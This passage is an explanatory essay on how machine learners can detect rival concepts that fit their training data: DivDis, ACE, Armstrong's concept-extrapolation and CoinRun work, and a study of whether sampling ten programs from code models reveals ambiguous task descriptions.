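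To find that question, the learner has to detect that a second concept also fits the photographs. Arbital suggests blocking the concept the learner has already found and training again, to see whether it can learn something substantially different. The learner could also generate random members of its concept and check whether it can tell them apart from the real positive examples. Here it could do so easily, because the real ones all contain tanks. That would suggest that "bright" leaves out something the positive examples share.

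### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turns the search for a second concept into a training method called DivDis. In its running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a learner could classify either the animal or the background. DivDis also needs some unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the classifier, which might include cows in the desert.

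DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must classify the labelled photographs correctly. On the unlabelled ones, training penalises the heads if their answers are statistically related. Lee and colleagues use this penalty instead of simply rewarding disagreement because a head that always contradicts another still relies on the same feature. Ideally, one head learns to classify animals and the other backgrounds. The program then selects the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. Labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert may be enough to identify the right head.

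In one test, the training set showed waterbirds only against water and landbirds only against land. Lee and colleagues measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way reached 34.8 per cent. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 per cent, because both had learned much the same thing. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent. With four labels from the new setting, it also did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

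It did worse on a standard dataset of celebrity faces, where the misleading feature only partly matched the labels. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55 per cent. Another method reached 81 per cent, but its designers had to tune it using labels for the misleading feature as well.

### How often the concepts come apart

DivDis can separate two concepts only if they disagree on some of the unlabelled cases. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the share of such cases the *mix rate*. DivDis is designed for two unrelated concepts that each accept half the cases, and so disagree on half of them. If the concepts disagree on only a tenth, the penalty pushes the heads to disagree on cases where the concepts agree. The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains its models to disagree as much as possible, and works best when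 the concepts conflict on every unlabelled case. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that these methods are highly sensitive to the unlabelled data.

With ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", the engineer specifies a minimum mix rate instead. If the rate is 10 per cent and there are 1,000 unlabelled photographs, the program finds the 100 on which its heads are already closest to disagreeing and trains them to disagree more confidently on those only. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent. ACE with a minimum of 10 per cent did best when the true rate was 10 per cent, but lost accuracy as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50 per cent, it did best at true rates of 50 per cent and above, and poorly below that. The engineer still has to guess the rate roughly right, although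 the program's error on held-out data can help somewhat.

The crate of oranges would be a hard case because "fruit of the sweet orange tree" and "round, orange-coloured thing" disagree on only 17 of its 1,000 items, a mix rate of 1.7 per cent. A program told to find 100 disagreements would have to make up at least 83. For poisoned burritos the rate is presumably zero, because the unlabelled data would contain none, so a program that drew its questions from that data would never ask about poison.

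Armstrong considers this dependence on the data useful. In AXRP episode 18, an interview with Filan, Armstrong describes images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, which are always both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds, because every curve of every digit predicts the label. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they include digits with mismatched left and right halves, a different distinction is useful. The unlabelled images show which of the many possible concepts actually give different labels.

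Armstrong calls carrying a concept over to such a new situation *concept extrapolation*. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do it, as when someone paints a car a new colour, but there can be several. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm things feel. A program can list the possible extensions, but a person may have to choose among them.

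In the CoinRun experiment, Armstrong and colleagues also tested an agent that never learned which of its two candidate goals was right, so it pursued the average of "get the coin" and "go right". It got the coin in 65.4 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the ordinary agent and 71.7 per cent for the agent whose goal a person had picked. About half the improvement therefore came from having a second candidate goal, and the other half from asking a person once which goal was right. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that the method made good progress with 25 of the changed levels instead of 50.

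Armstrong hopes the same approach would work for happiness. For a machine trained on videos of happy people, "produce videos like these" will always fit the data best. But Armstrong strongly believes, though hasn't proved, that "make people happy" should come soon after it on any list of explanations, far ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. A person could then reject the first explanation and choose the second.

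### Ten programs with the same mistake

Language models seem to make it easier to find rival concepts. An engineer can give a model the same request ten times and compare the answers. If they differ, the request was probably ambiguous, and the model can ask what the user meant. Several published code-writing systems do this.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested the assumption behind them on three older models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B). They used 378 task descriptions from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and Richter and Papadakis ran them on the same inputs to see whether the programs behaved differently.

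Comparing the programs gave no warning on 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the spoiled tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, because all ten programs did exactly the same thing. With 25 programs per task, the range was still 23.8 to 61.6 per cent.

On 23 to 55 per cent of the spoiled tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong. This sometimes happened with the original descriptions too. One asked for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. Many people would have made the same choice. Nobody could reliably guess the original from a description that has lost a requirement or contradicts itself, but the models failed to indicate that the description was unclear or incomplete.

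Richter and Papadakis then simulated conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. Whenever its ten programs disagreed, the model asked a question, and a second language model that knew the intended program answered it. The exchange ended when all ten programs agreed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and the percentage on which the programs agreed from the start but were wrong, so the model asked no questions.

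| Tasks | Solved without questions | Solved after questions | Solved with the original description | Wrong and never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |

Questions raised the score most on the incomplete tasks. On HumanEval, they brought the score close to the one for the original descriptions, but the gap had been fairly small from the start because the descriptions still included examples of inputs and correct outputs, which settled much of what the wording left open. On the contradictory tasks, questions made almost no difference.

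Some conversations also ended with the model's programs agreeing on a wrong answer after the user had answered its questions. The model bases its questions on differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, it asks about empty lists. The user's answer removes that difference, and the model stops asking because the programs now agree, though both are still wrong. The programs agreed on a wrong answer in 23.0 per cent of the ambiguous tasks before any questions and in 48.7 per cent at the end.

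More samples would catch some of these cases. The model has to write about 300 programs for each task to make it 95 per cent certain that the next one has less than a 1 per cent chance of behaving differently. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of one pass through the 378 problems at over $391 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 300 programs would reveal only readings of the request that the model already tends to produce. Ten samples from one model share a prior, as did the two ordinary networks that both relied on the background behind the birds. DivDis did better on the birds because its training pushed the second head's answers away from the first's. A coding model could similarly write a second program that fits the request but behaves differently, then ask the user to choose, though Richter and Papadakis didn't test this.
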